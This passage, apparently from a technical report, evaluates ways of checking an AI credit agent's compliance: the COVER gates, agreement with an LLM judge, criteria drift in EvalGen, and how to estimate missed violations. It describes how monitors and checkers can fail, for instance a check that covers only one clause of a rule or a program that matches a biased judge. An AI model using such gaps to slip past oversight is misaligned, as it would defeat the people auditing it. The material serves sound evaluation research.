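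Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates, using 36 synthetic records of the agent's actions. The table compares the gates with simpler ways of choosing predicates for code.

| Method | Judge calls removed | Predicates wrongly given to code | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of four models agree | 72.6% | 9 | 83.0% |
| All four models agree | 56.2% | 7 | 82.9% |
| COVER's gates | 27.4% | 3 | 85.0% |

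Precision is the share of the chosen predicates that are decidable. Every method does better than choosing at random, which would give 67.1%. The gates made fewer mistakes than unanimous agreement, but mostly because they sent only 20 predicates to code instead of 41. The precision of unanimous agreement would give between three and four mistakes in 20 predicates, and the gates made three. One more mistake would have lowered their precision to 80%.

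The gates rejected five of the seven wrong predicates that all four models had accepted, but they also rejected at least half of the right ones. Rhodes wanted COVER to beat the precision of unanimous agreement while removing a similar share of judge calls, and he reports that it did not meet that aim.

Rhodes attributes this mainly to the invariance gate, which tests whether a model reads the same fact from a record after the wording changes. It doesn't test whether the fact has the same meaning in a clear case and a doubtful one. One of the checks depended on whether the agent had given "restructuring advice", which is a judgment. The model gave the same reading every time, so rewording couldn't reveal the problem. Rhodes then had the model extract each fact five times, in case it was less consistent about judgment predicates. This separated judgment predicates from the others no better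 than chance, although only 20 predicates reached that test.

A check can also pass all four gates while covering only part of its rule. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the program checked only one. None of the gates compares the program with the full meaning of the rule. That comparison would require a person or another judge.

### Why agreement with a judge was a poor test

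Before designing the gates, Rhodes tried a simpler test on predicates from the EU's AI Act. A model wrote a check for each predicate, and Rhodes compared each check's verdicts with a reference judge's. If the two always agreed on one set of cases, the check could replace the judge.

This test accepted 43 of 173 predicates, and 79.1% of those 43 were decidable according to a language model's labels. But on 16 of the 43, the judge gave the same verdict in every case, so a program could match it by always returning that verdict. Of the other 27, only 66.7% were decidable, close to the 62.2% expected from random selection.

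Checks that matched the judge better on the first set of cases also matched it better on new ones, with agreement rising from 29.6% in the lowest group to 76.7% in the highest. But the share of decidable predicates didn't rise steadily with agreement on the first set. The test measured how well a program could imitate the judge, not whether the requirement has a fixed answer.

If a judge accepts every disclosure that contains the word "conflict", however vague, a program that searches for that word will match the judge's verdicts every time. The program would pass the test as a check for adequate disclosure, even though adequacy depends on what the client needs to know. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the agreement is already perfect. The same concern applies to PAJAMA's results on the datasets that GPT-4 labelled, where a high score may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

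### Validation on human labels

A developer therefore needs verdicts from people, but people may not have a settled standard when they start grading. Shankar and colleagues found this when they watched nine professionals who build software with language models use EvalGen. They gave each participant 100 outputs in which a model had extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets.

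The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some found rules they hadn't thought to put in the prompt, and some went back to change earlier grades. The team calls this *criteria drift*. It happened even to those who graded some outputs before choosing criteria, though they found that order helpful. One participant who had started with the criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

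Participants also had trouble grading some properties that code handles easily, such as whether a text stayed under a word limit. Three found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving each output a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7, with individual ratings from 1 to 6. The study shows that criteria drift can happen among experienced developers on a simple task, but it can't establish how common drift is because it covered only nine people using one tool for less than an hour.

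If the standard changes halfway through grading, the early and late labels reflect different requirements, and a judge tuned on all of them would learn a mixture of the two. The developer can use a first batch to settle the criteria, write them down, and regrade that batch. The developer can then measure how well the checkers work on a fresh batch that is graded under the final criteria and kept out of the tuning. Labeling each predicate separately also shows which checker needs repair.

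In the example at the start of this section, labelling a random sample of 200 replies would turn up only about four violations, too few to measure what share of violations each checker catches. Labelling every reply that the code flagged and a sample of those that only the judge flagged would give good estimates of precision with little effort.

False passes are much harder to measure. If the errors are independent, the two checkers leave 9,229 replies unflagged, 12 of which are violations. A person who reads 300 of these replies at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding no violations. But finding none is also consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1%, or some 90 missed violations. To tell whether the number missed is closer to 12 or 90, the developer has to label far more of the replies that both checkers passed, or plant known violations and count how many get through,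 though planting measures recall only for the kinds of violation the developer thought to plant.
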